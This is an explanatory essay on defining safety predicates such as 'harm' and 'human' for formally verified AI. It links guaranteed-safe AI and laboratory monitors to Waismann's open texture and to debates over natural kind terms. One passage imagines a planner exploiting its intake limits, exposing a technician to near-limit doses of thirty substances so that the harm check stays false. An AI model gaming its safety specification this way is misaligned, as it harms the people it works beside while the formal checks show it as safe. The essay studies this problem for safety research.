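# Open texture of empirical concepts and the definition of safety predicates over an AI's world model

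## What does it mean to define "harm" or "human" over a world model?

A safety predicate is a condition, such as "a human comes to harm" or "this flask holds a controlled substance", written precisely enough for a computer to check against a mathematical model of the world. Some AI safety researchers want a computer to prove, before an AI system acts, that its actions will almost certainly never make such a condition true. The proof requires a written definition of the condition, but it may be impossible to write a complete one. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that no empirical concept has a definition that settles every possible case in advance, a feature philosophers call open texture.

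The best-known proposal for proofs of this kind is "guaranteed safe AI", a family of approaches that David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and co-authors described in 2024. Each approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs change the world outside it. A safety specification states mathematically which of those changes are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This dependence on the world model limits the guarantee considerably. If the model of a building omits its gas pipes, a certificate of safety for that building does not cover the effects of a gas leak.

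The idea has institutional backing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its research directions, but acknowledges that world models with formal guarantees remain hard to construct. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run a programme called Safeguarded AI since mid-2024, but has changed the programme's direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that commercial AI models were improving so fast that he expected many of the capabilities he had planned to fund to arrive anyway. The agency moved £18 million into general tools for modelling and verification, and the programme now starts with cybersecurity.

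Proofs are becoming easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the language model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, the sort of work that used to take experts years. Ammann argues in *Safeguarded AI*, the ARIA programme's restated thesis of May 2026, that as proof search scales up, trust increasingly depends on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so those are what people have to understand and audit. This is manageable for compiled code, because the specification's terms refer to memory and machine instructions, which engineers designed and defined. It is harder for a specification that refers to harm, a concept nobody designed.

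### States, predicates and one specification

A state of a model assigns a value to every one of its variables, such as each temperature and position at a given moment. A predicate is a function from states to true or false, or equivalently, the set of states in which the condition holds. *noDice* (2026), a paper on inference for probabilistic programs, uses the same label for both. Defining "harm" over a world model therefore means classifying every state the model can represent as harmful or not, including states no one has examined.

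The notation for specifications comes from probabilistic model checking, a set of methods for computing how likely a randomly evolving system is to behave in a certain way. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) sets it out for Markov chains, models in which the present state alone fixes the odds of the next one. In that notation a simple safety specification looks like this:

P≤0.01 [ F Harm ]

The letter F stands for "eventually". In words: the probability of ever reaching a state where Harm is true is at most 0.01.

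A toy calculation suggests that the choice of what counts as harm can decide whether a system passes. Suppose that on any given day a laboratory's owners retire it with probability 0.001, somebody suffers a serious burn with probability 0.00001, and somebody breathes in an irritant and has a headache for an hour with probability 0.0001. Either accident closes the laboratory for good; on all other days work carries on. The chance that the laboratory's history ends in a burn is the burn's share of the total daily chance of ending, 0.00001 / 0.00111, or about 0.009. If Harm covers only burns, the specification holds. If it also covers headaches, the chance of ending in harm rises to 0.00011 / 0.00111, or about 0.099, and the same laboratory misses the target by a factor of ten. Dalrymple, Skalse and co-authors concede that "harm" has contested edge cases of this sort.

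A specification can also be comparative. People get hurt in laboratories that have no AI in them, so it may be unfair to charge every injury to the machine, and Ammann gives as an example an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. That repairs the accounting. It leaves the predicate where it was, since somebody still has to say which outcomes are harmful before anyone can compare their probabilities. (Some researchers build the comparison into the definition of harm itself, with the mathematics of cause and effect.)

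A model's ontology is the set of objects, properties and states it uses to describe the world. One model of a room might contain people and furniture, while another contains only a grid of air temperatures. A predicate can refer only to what is in its model's ontology. Grounding a predicate means connecting it to the model's variables so that it is true in the states people mean by the word. A predicate called "Human" can be a well-defined function from states to true or false and still be badly grounded, because its name doesn't affect the mathematics, and every proof would still hold if the predicate were renamed "Predicate 17".

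### An automated chemistry laboratory

Take a laboratory in which a robot arm, pumps and heaters carry out experiments that an AI planner designs. The planner may do whatever is useful, on two conditions: it must not make a controlled substance, and it must not harm a human. Its world model tracks the vessels, the molecules in them, and every object in the room larger than a cat, which the model calls a "body". Some of the variables are:

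- contents(v, m), the amount of molecule m in vessel v
- height(b) and warmth(b), the height of body b above the floor and its surface temperature
- force(b), the force with which the robot arm presses on body b
- intake(b, m), the amount of molecule m that body b has breathed in or absorbed since yesterday

An engineer in a hurry might write the three predicates as follows.

- Controlled(v): for some molecule m on the official list, contents(v, m) > 0
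- Human(b): height(b) > 1 metre, and warmth(b) lies between 25 and 40 °C
- Harm: for some body b, Human(b) is true, and either force(b) > 150 newtons or, for some molecule m, intake(b, m) > limit(m)

The specification then bounds the probability of ever reaching a state in which Harm is true or Controlled(v) is true of some vessel.

The formulas have obvious faults. Human is true of a tall incubator. It is false of a technician who has fainted and lies on the floor, so Harm stays false however hard the arm presses on her. Controlled is true of a clean flask with one stray molecule in it, which no instrument would detect. Testing reveals faults like these, and a better formula removes them.

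The limits on intake have a subtler flaw. Each limit is a proxy for health, since people who stay below it usually stay well. That holds in ordinary laboratories, where people seldom come near the limit for more than one or two substances at once. But a planner that searches for the fastest schedule gains nothing by staying well below the limits. It may settle on a plan that exposes a technician to 99 percent of the limit for thirty substances on the same day, which makes her ill while Harm stays false. The search favours plans that the formula permits, and some of them are fast because the formula doesn't rule out what is wrong with them. Dalrymple, Skalse and co-authors acknowledge the general problem that a proxy can fail once a system optimises against it.

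Working systems already check conditions like these, though with easier concepts. *LabGuard* (2026) describes software that turns written laboratory rules into monitors. From the rule "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations", it derives a constraint type, chemical incompatibility, and a pair of named substances, and blocks any transfer that would combine them. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes VERID, a system that encodes container capacity, clearance around moving parts, maximum stirring speeds and chemical compatibility tables as invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state. VERID tests each plan against these invariants in a simulated copy of the laboratory before any hardware moves.

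People rarely disagree about what these conditions mean. It is clear, for example, whether a beaker has room for another 50 millilitres. But the conditions don't cover every hazard. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes a framework for safe execution that requires safe termination for unknown chemical reactions and hazards beyond the formal model. Stopping is sensible, but it presupposes that some instrument or person can tell when the model no longer covers what is happening in the laboratory.

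### Handing the predicate to a neural network

One response to the fainted technician is to add a clause to the formula, then another for people in insulated suits, and so on. This is unlikely to work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that a foolproof account of what is unacceptable could require spelling out an exponentially large number of behaviours. It also counts imperfect specification as a difficulty for formally certified safety in particular, and recommends accepting a standard below a complete guarantee.

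Dalrymple, Skalse and co-authors do not assume that people will write every predicate by hand. They rank safety specifications on a scale of ambition that runs from level 0, where there is no specification at all, up to level 7. Level 4 matters most here, because at that level neural networks bind human concepts to physical states. In the laboratory, an engineer would delete the clause about height and temperature and put a trained network N in its place. N takes in the variables that describe a body, perhaps with camera images, and returns true or false. Engineers would train it on many examples that people had labelled "human" or "not human". A predicate of this sort is a neural predicate, and the rest of the specification can stay as it was:

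Harm: for some body b, N(b) is true, and either force(b) > 150 newtons or, for some molecule m, intake(b, m) > limit(m)

This division of labour is attractive because logic handles "for some body" and "either … or" well, and a network handles recognition, which hand-written rules have always done poorly. A network trained on pictures of people lying down will probably classify the technician correctly. A formula that contains a network can also still be verified in principle. Ammann, writing about formal models that contain neural networks, calls the difficulty more practical than semantic, because a network is a continuous function and the mathematics can accommodate continuous functions.

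The formula can be written with the learned classifier N in place of a definition of "human", but a completed proof would then establish only that the planner has at most a 1 percent chance of ever hurting a body for which N returns true. The public wants that guarantee for humans. Whether N returns true for humans is the grounding problem, and the proof does not address it, since N appears in it only as a function with certain weights. An auditor could read the old formula's clause about height and object to it. With N she can test as many examples as she has time for, but the cases she does not think of are likely to be ones that the people who labelled the training data did not think of either.

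Designers could instead define harm in plain English. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose variables are sentences, each true or false, to which a trained predictor assigns probabilities. A guardrail withholds any answer whose release would raise the predicted probability of a harmful event H too far above what it would be if the system stayed silent. H could be an ordinary sentence, though not every sentence qualifies as a variable. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" qualifies, but "Red is the best color" must first be rewritten as a report of a person's preference. "A human comes to harm in the laboratory tomorrow" resembles the sentence about rain when the harm is a burn, but it is uncomfortably close to the sentence about red when the harm is an hour's headache.

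Bengio and colleagues treat H as a "designer-specified event" and do not resolve how to choose the right one, which they call an important and very difficult normative question. Defining H well enough to withstand optimisation, they add, would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They also concede that a model's skill with language does not guarantee that its sentences refer to what people intend. They argue that H need not be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system, so a poor choice would not corrupt the predictor's training. But a poor choice could still weaken the guardrail, which is the part of the system meant to protect the technician.

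Whether an engineer or a network supplies the laboratory's predicates, two questions remain. The first is whether a definition gives the right answer in cases nobody had in mind when making it, such as a compound that no chemist had imagined when the official list closed. The second is whether the definition still means anything if the variables change. For example, Controlled(v) is a condition on contents(v, m), the amount of a given molecule m in a vessel v. Suppose the laboratory replaces its world model with a more accurate one that describes the flask as a cloud of electrons around atomic nuclei and has no variable for molecules. The formula is then neither true nor false of any state in the new model until somebody works out which arrangements of electrons and nuclei correspond to the molecules in the old one.

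## What is open texture, and how does it differ from vagueness?

Friedrich Waismann was associated with the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists, many of whom held that the meaning of a statement is the method of verifying it. In *Verifiability* (1945, reprinted in 1968), he attacked a strict version of that view, on which a statement about a physical object is shorthand for statements about experience. For example, "There is a cat next door" would mean that anyone who goes next door will see a certain shape, feel fur, hear purring if they stroke it, and so on. On this view, these experiences are the statement's whole meaning, so "and so on" has to stand for something definite.

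### The cat and the gold

*Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes an example from Waismann. A woman goes next door, sees the cat, strokes it and makes it purr, but later it grows to a gigantic size, or dies and comes back to life. Waismann asks whether to call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. *Rethinking Hart* (Zeifert, 2020) collects other cases from the same paper by Waismann. In one, a friend vanishes as you step forward to shake his hand, and a few seconds later he is back and you can grasp it. In another, a being looks, talks and behaves like a man but is only one span tall, about the width of a spread hand.

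Waismann thought that even scientific definitions could fail to settle unforeseen cases. Gold has a spectrum with characteristic lines, which seems to define it exactly, yet chemists might find a substance that looked like gold, passed every chemical test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation. Waismann admits that such things don't happen, but says they could. People have distinguished gold from alloys and other metals because they needed to, but they have never considered the many other ways in which a substance could differ from ordinary gold.

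The argument then runs as follows.

1. If the meaning of "there is a cat next door" were a set of experiences, that set would have to settle whether the statement was true, whatever happened afterwards.
2. For any set that people write down, some further experience, such as the cat's resurrection, would leave them unsure what to say.
3. A new clause can deal with that experience, but other possibilities will remain.
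4. So no set of experiences is equivalent to the statement, no series of observations verifies it conclusively, and its terms have definitions that are always open to correction.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which Waismann does not prove. He supports it with examples and with the general point that descriptions of real things are never complete, which is easy to confuse with open texture itself. In a later paper, which Bix (1991) discusses in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, he wrote that however many facts someone lists about a chair, there is always another to add. Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, reads Waismann as arguing that because people can't describe every situation in which they might use a word, they can't define the word for all of them.

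Open texture is still a different problem from having more left to check. Once zoologists have measured everything they can think of about the giant animal, another measurement would make their description more complete, but it might bring them no closer to knowing whether "cat" is the right word. Similarly, better cameras in the automated laboratory would improve its records but would not settle how to classify what they recorded. Verification can also fail when the terms are perfectly defined. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Both "even" and "prime" are exact, but nobody can verify the conjecture by checking the even numbers one at a time, because there are infinitely many.

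### A blurred boundary and a missing one

Shapiro and Roberts say that a predicate P has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor any non-linguistic fact determines whether P is true or false of *a*. The object need not exist, and established use includes official definitions as well as everyday talk. This definition does not mention verification. Vecht (2020), in *Open texture clarified*, finds no consensus on how many concepts have open texture. Waismann wrote in one place that most but not all empirical concepts have it, and in another that every concept leaves room for doubt.

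Waismann holds that a more accurate rule can remove vagueness, which he illustrates with "heap" and "pink", but not open texture. "Tall" is vague because people may hesitate over a man of 1.80 metres. Shapiro and Roberts settle such cases by stipulating that a man is tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. The figure is arbitrary, but it works because everyone knew beforehand that the doubtful cases differed in height. Nobody could have written a rule for "gold" that covered the new radiation, because nobody had thought of the radiation.

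Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, concedes that the 2019 definition may not be enough to separate open texture from vagueness. On some theories of vagueness, the facts and the way we use the word "tall" also fail to determine whether the man of 1.80 metres is tall. Shapiro adds that cases of open texture typically arise unexpectedly, in a new context or a thought experiment. This is a difference in how the cases arise, not in their logic, but it is probably the more useful distinction for an engineer, because she can search a model for borderline heights but not for a kind of difference that has never occurred to her.

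Ben-Yami (2015), in *Vagueness and Family Resemblance*, draws the contrast more sharply with two examples from Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose ideas Waismann spent years explaining. Someone who points at the floor and says "stay roughly here" has drawn a blurred boundary. The rules of tennis set no limit on how high a player may throw the ball, because the height has never mattered. If it ever does, the players will have to invent a new rule rather than sharpen an old one.

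A sharpened word can still have open texture. The rule about 1.835 metres depends on measurements of length agreeing with one another. Waismann imagined a world in which rod *a* matches rod *b*, and *b* matches *c*, yet *a* is shorter than *c* when the two are laid side by side. In that world a man might match one rod of 1.835 metres but be shorter than another that matched the first, and the rule would not settle whether he was tall. Waismann called open texture "something like the possibility of vagueness", and Ogleznev warns that this does not make it a kind of vagueness, just as the possibility of error is not a kind of error.

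Waismann thought that mathematical concepts are "closed" and have no open texture. A triangle, for example, is completely fixed by its three sides. Shapiro considers this exemption too generous. According to Leonhard Euler's theorem about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Geometers had proved theorems about polyhedra since antiquity, but nothing they had written determined whether the frame was a counterexample or not a polyhedron at all. Some mathematicians excluded such figures, while others looked for a more general theorem that covered them.

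Rigorous definitions now seem to have settled the question, which is encouraging for safety predicates, since a formula over a model's variables is also mathematics. But whoever defines a concept rigorously makes a choice that the old word left open. The word "human" may have plenty of open texture even though the laboratory's formula for Human, which is meant to capture it, has none.

### When a background assumption fails

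The philosopher Simon Blackburn has a more practical example of open texture than giant cats, which Shapiro and Roberts take up. The word "mother" is not vague in the way that "heap" is. For most of history, the woman who produced the ovum also carried the foetus and, adoption and stepmothers aside, reared the child. Then medicine made it possible for one woman to supply the ovum, another to carry the foetus and a third to bring up the child. Blackburn thinks it fruitless to ask which of them is the real mother. People had never needed to rank the three criteria for being a mother, because the criteria had gone together.

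Shapiro and Roberts say that the word's normal use presupposes that the three criteria agree, and suggest that open texture often appears when a presupposition fails. The same may happen to a predicate that a neural network learns from examples. If everything labelled "human" in the training data was warm, alive and able to speak, and nothing else had all three features, the labels don't show how to classify something that has only two of them.

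New cases are usually easy to deal with once they have turned up. Shapiro and Roberts list three remedies:

- The linguistic community can decide the case one way or the other.
- The word can take on two senses, or come to depend on the interests of the people using it.
- People can coin new terms, such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother".

Some open texture may remain after any of these three remedies. They also come only after somebody has noticed the case, but a safety proof has to come before the AI system acts.

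Ordinary speakers can tolerate this. Shapiro and Roberts distinguish clarity, which requires a word to be well enough defined in the situations where people use it, from precision, which requires it to be defined in every possible situation. They think communication needs only clarity. Waismann, too, thought a concept was good if it served its purpose. A safety specification has a more demanding purpose, because the planner's search may lead to situations where nobody has ever used the word.

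### A point about meaning or about knowledge?

In *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025), Ben-Yami argues that philosophers should follow Wittgenstein's version of the idea rather than Waismann's. He complains, among other things, that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate semantic points, about what a word applies to, from epistemic ones, about what people can know. The passage about the cat supports this complaint. It starts by asking whether anyone can be certain that the statement was true, which depends on evidence, and then asks what to call the animal, which could remain unclear even to someone who had all the evidence. J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher writing at about the same time, separated the two more clearly. He wrote that if a real goldfinch exploded or quoted Virginia Woolf, we would not say we had been wrong to call it a goldfinch, but would not know what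 to say.

Ben-Yami also objects that Waismann seems to think people draw boundaries only by means of definitions. People often use examples instead, as when someone explains the word "game" by describing a few games and adding "and similar things". Waismann's account is therefore too narrow, but this gives little reason to hope that a trained network will avoid open texture by learning from examples, since Wittgenstein's point about games is that examples leave boundaries undrawn too. Finally, Ben-Yami rejects the phrase about the possibility of vagueness. The tennis example suggests why, since the rules already have a gap, which is different from vagueness that might arise later.

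Wittgenstein's own example, in section 80 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, is a chair that disappears when someone goes to fetch it, reappears, and then seems to disappear again. It closely resembles Waismann's vanishing friend and does not seem to separate meaning from knowledge much better, since the observer may be hallucinating. In 2015 Ben-Yami himself wrote that Wittgenstein does not always clearly distinguish cases without rules from vague ones, and credited Waismann with distinguishing them carefully. The Wittgenstein scholars Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker had earlier objected that Waismann's talk of incomplete concepts rests on a distorted idea of what a complete set of rules would be. Bix regards this as mostly a dispute about philosophical style, because Waismann agreed that a complete set of rules was unreachable and that ordinary speech did well without one.

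The core of the argument survives these criticisms, and it does not depend on the dispute about verification. Even when people know all the relevant facts about a case, their past use of a word may not determine whether the word applies. "Mother" and "polyhedron" are good evidence that this has happened. Waismann's stronger claim, that it could happen to almost any empirical word however carefully people define it, rests on imagined cases and is more doubtful. (Many philosophers exempt words such as "gold", on the ground that nature settles what they apply to.)

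Lawyers know the term from H. L. A. Hart, who borrowed it in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Legislators could easily have thought of these objects, whereas Waismann had in mind discoveries that nobody can yet imagine. Bix concludes that Hart's idea is substantially different, and that Hart was mainly giving policy reasons for leaving judges some discretion. Zeifert places both men's cases on one continuum, from the predictable to the wholly novel. Roller skates are closer to what Waismann called vagueness, but Hart's approach is in one respect the better guide to safety specifications. As Zeifert points out, Waismann starts from a thing and asks what to call it, which is difficult only when the thing is very strange. Hart starts from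 a word in a rule and asks what it covers, and then a small departure from the standard case is enough to raise a doubt. An engineer who has written "harm" into a specification likewise has to work out what the word covers.

### Three gaps in the laboratory's predicates

Suppose the laboratory's robot arm presses on a technician's shoulder with 140 newtons and leaves a bruise. The world model has a variable for force, and Harm is false because the threshold is 150 newtons. People may disagree about whether a bruise is harm, but this is a borderline case inside the model, like the disagreement about "tall". The laboratory's owners can lower the threshold to 100 newtons before anybody gets hurt. They can also have the verifier repeat the proof for every threshold a reasonable person might choose.

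Now suppose the technician has an artificial hand wired to her nerves, and the arm crushes it with a force of 200 newtons. The ordinary use of "harm" may not settle whether this is harm to a human or damage to equipment, since it developed among people whose hands were all flesh. The model also lacks a variable for the distinction. It records 200 newtons on one body, exactly as it would for a living hand, so both events can put the model in the same state. Any predicate then has the same value for both, and rewriting Harm will not separate them until somebody adds a variable. Waismann's man one span tall would not be represented as a body at all, because the model tracks only objects larger than a cat, so Harm would stay false whatever the arm did to him.

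A model can also lack a variable when the meaning of "harm" is clear. A noise that deafens the technician is certainly harm, but this model has no variable for sound. An engineer can find this kind of omission by asking a doctor what injures people, but she is less likely to find a distinction that doctors have never had to draw.

The remaining gap appears when engineers replace the model's ontology, so that a formula's variables no longer exist. Physics went through a similar change. Before 1905, "simultaneous" described a relation between two events, but Albert Einstein showed that the relation also depends on a frame of reference, roughly the state of motion from which someone measures. A predicate Simultaneous(e, f), written for the old physics, has no variable for the frame. Shapiro and Roberts consider this close to open texture but more complex, because a physical theory drove the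 change and there was more to do than classify an unexpected case. Someone has to work out what the predicate amounts to in the new theory, because moving a threshold would not repair it, and for simultaneity the answer is a different relation for each frame.

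## Does the world itself settle what a word applies to?

Many philosophers think Waismann was wrong about gold, because chemists can find out what gold is, so nobody has to decide. Their reply relies on semantic externalism, the view that what a word applies to depends partly on the world around its users, and not only on what they believe or have written down. Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke developed this view around 1970, mainly for natural kind terms, words such as "gold", "water" and "tiger" that people use for things with a shared underlying nature. If they are right, a word like "gold" can have a definite boundary long before anyone knows where it lies.

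### Pointing at samples

In his January 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke supposes that gold is blue and that an optical illusion near the mines makes it look yellow. He thinks the newspapers would then announce that gold is blue, not that gold doesn't exist. Iron pyrites looks like gold to a beginner but isn't gold. So looking like gold is neither necessary nor sufficient for being gold. Kripke imagines a naming ceremony, which he admits is artificial, in which somebody points at some lumps and defines gold as the substance that nearly all of them are made of. From then on, the word refers to that substance, whatever it turns out to be. It turned out to be the element with 79 protons in each nucleus, so on Kripke's view nothing without them could have been gold, however closely it resembled gold.

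Putnam applies the idea to Archimedes in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Suppose a piece of metal, X, would have passed every test for gold in ancient Greece, although a modern laboratory can easily tell it from gold. Archimedes would have called X gold, and Putnam holds that he would have been wrong even by the meaning of his own Greek word. His best argument is that Archimedes would have changed his mind given more evidence. In some experiment X would have behaved unlike the rest of his gold, perhaps by separating into two metals when it melted. Seeing this would have made Archimedes doubt that X was gold, and hearing about its structure would have convinced him that it was not. If he had used the word for anything that passed his tests, he would have had no reason to change his mind.

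Something close to Waismann's imaginary gold exists. Gold-198 behaves chemically like ordinary gold but is radioactive, because each nucleus has an extra neutron. Chemists call it gold, since it has 79 protons. An externalist would say the chemists are applying the old word correctly and had nothing to decide.

### What a specification writer would gain

On this view, an engineer could define a predicate without writing a formula for it. She would collect samples, together with some foils, which are lookalikes that the word must not cover. As Schloeder explains in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds* (2025), Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher have worked out a version of externalism along these lines. They add a list of observable properties, such as softness and ductility in the case of gold. The word then refers to everything that has the inner constitution which helps to cause those properties in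 every sample and which none of the foils has. In the automated laboratory, the procedure might be:

1. Store the samples, the foils and the list of properties.
2. Work out, from the current world model, which underlying feature helps to cause the properties in the samples and is absent from the foils.
3. Make the predicate true of whatever has that feature.
4. When a better model arrives, keep the samples and repeat step 2.

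Samples are attractive because they survive a change of ontology. The variables in a formula may not exist in the new ontology, but the sample in the reference flask is unchanged. The engineer can also point at a substance before anybody has analysed it, and leave chemists to determine later what counts as that substance.

She can't use their findings before they make them. A verifier has to check the predicate that step 3 yields today. If today's model can't distinguish X from gold, the proof will treat X as gold, and the certificate may be wrong about X even though the word "gold" never covered it. Externalism replaces a gap in meaning with a gap in knowledge. That is progress because research can close the gap in knowledge, but the planner may act before it does.

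### Samples with more than one nature

Step 2 also assumes that the samples share one relevant nature. Kripke concedes that they may not. He says that if the original lumps had turned out to be two substances, people might have declared that there were two kinds of gold, or might have stopped using the word.

Jade is the usual real example. The word covers two minerals with similar textures: nephrite, which contains calcium, magnesium and iron, and jadeite, which contains sodium and aluminium. Putnam says that the Chinese do not recognise a difference between the two. The history seems more awkward for him than that. *Contra to Putnam's Twin Earth* (2009), a blog post drawing on the philosopher Joseph LaPorte's work, recounts that a large shipment of jadeite reached China in the late eighteenth century. Until then, Chinese jade had been nephrite. People could tell by touch that the stone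 was different and called it "new jade", but they came to use it much like the old kind. According to Metapsychology's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, a review of LaPorte's book, they extended the word only after a period of debate.

The Chinese accepted jadeite as jade, although it did not share the nature of the old samples. If "jade" had always referred to whatever shared that nature, they should have rejected jadeite as an imitation. LaPorte argues in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* that the earlier use of a word leaves such cases open and that people then refine the word, so rejecting jadeite would have been equally correct. He also says that scientists made "whales are mammals, not fish" true by refining the terms, rather than discovering that it was true. Shared structure does not guarantee that people will extend a word either. Jewellers extended "topaz", originally a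 word for a yellow stone, to blue stones of the same composition, but kept "ruby" for red stones, although a blue sapphire is the same mineral.

An externalist could answer that "jade" and "ruby" are words for traders, who care about touch and colour, and that the theory was meant for scientific words. Longy, in *Do we need two notions of natural kind*, disagrees about "jade", which she thinks behaved exactly like a natural kind term until the 1860s. She proposes to distinguish scientific natural kinds from common ones. That may save the theory, but an engineer who points at a piece of jade then has to say whether she means the scientific kind or the common one.

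Schloeder's own example is harder to dismiss because it concerns a chemical element. In 1913 the chemist Frederick Soddy reported that ten places in the periodic table held more than forty substances. Those that shared a place were chemically indistinguishable but differed in weight. Ordinary lead had an atomic weight of 207.1, while the calculated weight of Radium G, the end product of radium's decay, was 206.0. Soddy wrote that Radium G should be lead. His colleague Alexander Russell thought it was a different element that chemists could not separate from lead. According to Schloeder, chemists spoke both ways for about a decade without arguing over what "lead" really meant, then settled on calling such substances isotopes of one element. He argues that the word had not already determined the answer, because if it had, these chemists ought to have been looking for that answer, and none of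 them were.

The case is suggestive, but silence is weak evidence, because a question can have an answer that nobody bothers to look for. The number of protons explains so much of lead's behaviour that it was always the most likely candidate for lead's nature. But it doesn't explain why one sample is heavier than another, and in 1913 it was apparently still an open question whether the difference in weight mattered. If Schloeder is right, gold-198 counts as gold because of a choice chemists made in the years after Soddy's report.

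### Newton's "mass"

Physicists faced a similar problem with "mass". In the theory of relativity, a body's rest mass is the same for every observer, while its relativistic mass increases with its speed:

relativistic mass = rest mass / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. At everyday speeds, rest mass and relativistic mass are almost equal. At 60 percent of the speed of light, the square root is 0.8, so a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. Isaac Newton used one word for mass, and nothing he said or measured distinguished between these two quantities.

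Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science quoted in *Meaning spaces*, denied that anyone could derive Newton's laws from Einstein's by considering only low speeds. The results look like Newton's laws, but Kuhn thought that words such as "mass" no longer referred to the same things. Hartry Field took a less drastic view in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). He held that no fact determines whether Newton meant rest mass or relativistic mass, and that his word "mass" partially denoted both. A sentence of Newton's is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and neither if the readings disagree.

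Some simple sentences show how the rule works.

| Sentence | Rest mass | Relativistic mass | Field's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brick has more mass than the feather beside it | true | true | true |
| A body's mass does not depend on its speed | true | false | neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | false | true | neither |
| Mass does not depend on speed, and momentum is mass times velocity | false | false | false |

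The third line follows from the figures above. The momentum of the 1-kilogram body at 60 percent of the speed of light is 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, in units of kilograms times the speed of light. Rest mass times velocity gives only 0.6. The fourth line joins two things Newton believed, and no single quantity satisfies both. So Field can say that Newton was right about bricks and feathers and wrong in his theory as a whole, without claiming that Newton had chosen between two quantities he didn't know about.

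Newton's use of "mass" relied as much on his equation for momentum, which relativistic mass preserves, as on the constancy of mass. So the fact that most physicists now use "mass" for rest mass alone is not enough to show, as an externalist might claim, that Newton was talking about rest mass all along. Schloeder, by contrast, objects that Field leaves too little open. If "lead" partially denoted several isotopes, Schloeder argues, then "Radium G is lead" was neither true nor false, and scientists should have respected that fact, yet they seem to have been free to choose whether to count Radium G as lead. This objection is weaker than it looks, because people can accept that a sentence has been neither true nor false so far and then give the word a sharper meaning.

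### The order in which cases turn up

Mark Wilson argued in *Predicate Meets Property* (1982) that what a word comes to cover can depend on an accident of history. He imagines Druids on a remote island where the only large things that fly are birds. They watch an aeroplane land and call it a great silver bird. From then on they count aeroplanes as birds, and feel that they are using the word as they always have. But suppose the aeroplane had crashed unseen in the jungle, and they had later found it with the crew living inside. They would have called it a great silver house, and might well have gone on to deny that such things were birds. Their use of "bird" before the aeroplane arrived was the same in both stories, so it can hardly have determined which later use was correct.

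Putnam's own theory allows for cases similar to that of the islanders, which weakens the reply that they are mistaken to say "bird" because aeroplanes don't have the inner nature of birds. In his Twin Earth thought experiment, the lakes and rivers of a planet otherwise like ours contain XYZ, a liquid that resembles water but has a different composition. Putnam says that visitors from Earth who analysed XYZ would conclude that it was not water, but that if XYZ and H₂O had both been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water. Whether XYZ is water therefore depends on whether people met it early enough for it to be among their samples.

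The same could happen to people who label examples for a neural predicate. Suppose they first decide that the technician's wired artificial hand is part of her. They may then be inclined to say the same of a robot arm across the room that she controls through the same nerves. If they had considered the robot arm first, they would probably have called it equipment, and they might have hesitated over the hand.

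### Whose purposes count?

For specification writers, the most serious objection is Shapiro and Roberts's point that how people classify things depends on what the classification is for. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists have more reason to group them with oranges. Putnam accepts part of this. He says that two liquids are the same if they share their important properties, and that importance depends on people's interests. Normally the important properties are structural, but someone who uses XYZ as water may call it water. He also says it depends on the context whether an animal on Mars that looks just like a tiger, but has silicon-based chemistry, is a tiger.

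Shapiro and Roberts take no position on whether nature has the divisions that externalists rely on. They object to the assumption that scientific purposes always decide what a word covers. Even the sciences have different purposes, and it isn't obvious who determines that a given word is a natural kind term. Other critics say that externalism rests on a view of hidden essences that most philosophers of science reject, though Raatikainen (2021), in *Natural kind terms again*, argues that externalism is more defensible than they suppose. The dispute matters to engineers defining safety predicates because these predicates exist to protect people, and the feature that best explains how the samples behave may not be the reason people need protection.

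### The laboratory's three predicates

"Controlled substance" is a legal category built out of chemical ones. The externalist reply works well for the individual entries on the official list. If a flask holds an oddly coloured powder, a chemist can find out whether it has the same molecular structure as the reference sample, and no one has to decide what the drug's name means. But Putnam notes that "water" may mean the pure substance in one context and the contents of Lake Michigan in another. Chemistry alone therefore won't settle whether one stray molecule makes a flask "contain" a drug, or whether an entry covers a version of the drug in which a heavier isotope has replaced the hydrogen.

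Controlled drugs as a whole share no hidden nature that makes them controlled. Opiates and anabolic steroids may be on the same list, but only because legislators put them there. Putnam calls a word with a single defining condition, such as "hunter" for one who hunts, a "one-criterion" word, and allows that stipulation can create such words. A chemist could say exactly how a new compound resembled the drugs on the list, but she could not discover that it was already controlled unless the legal definition covered it.

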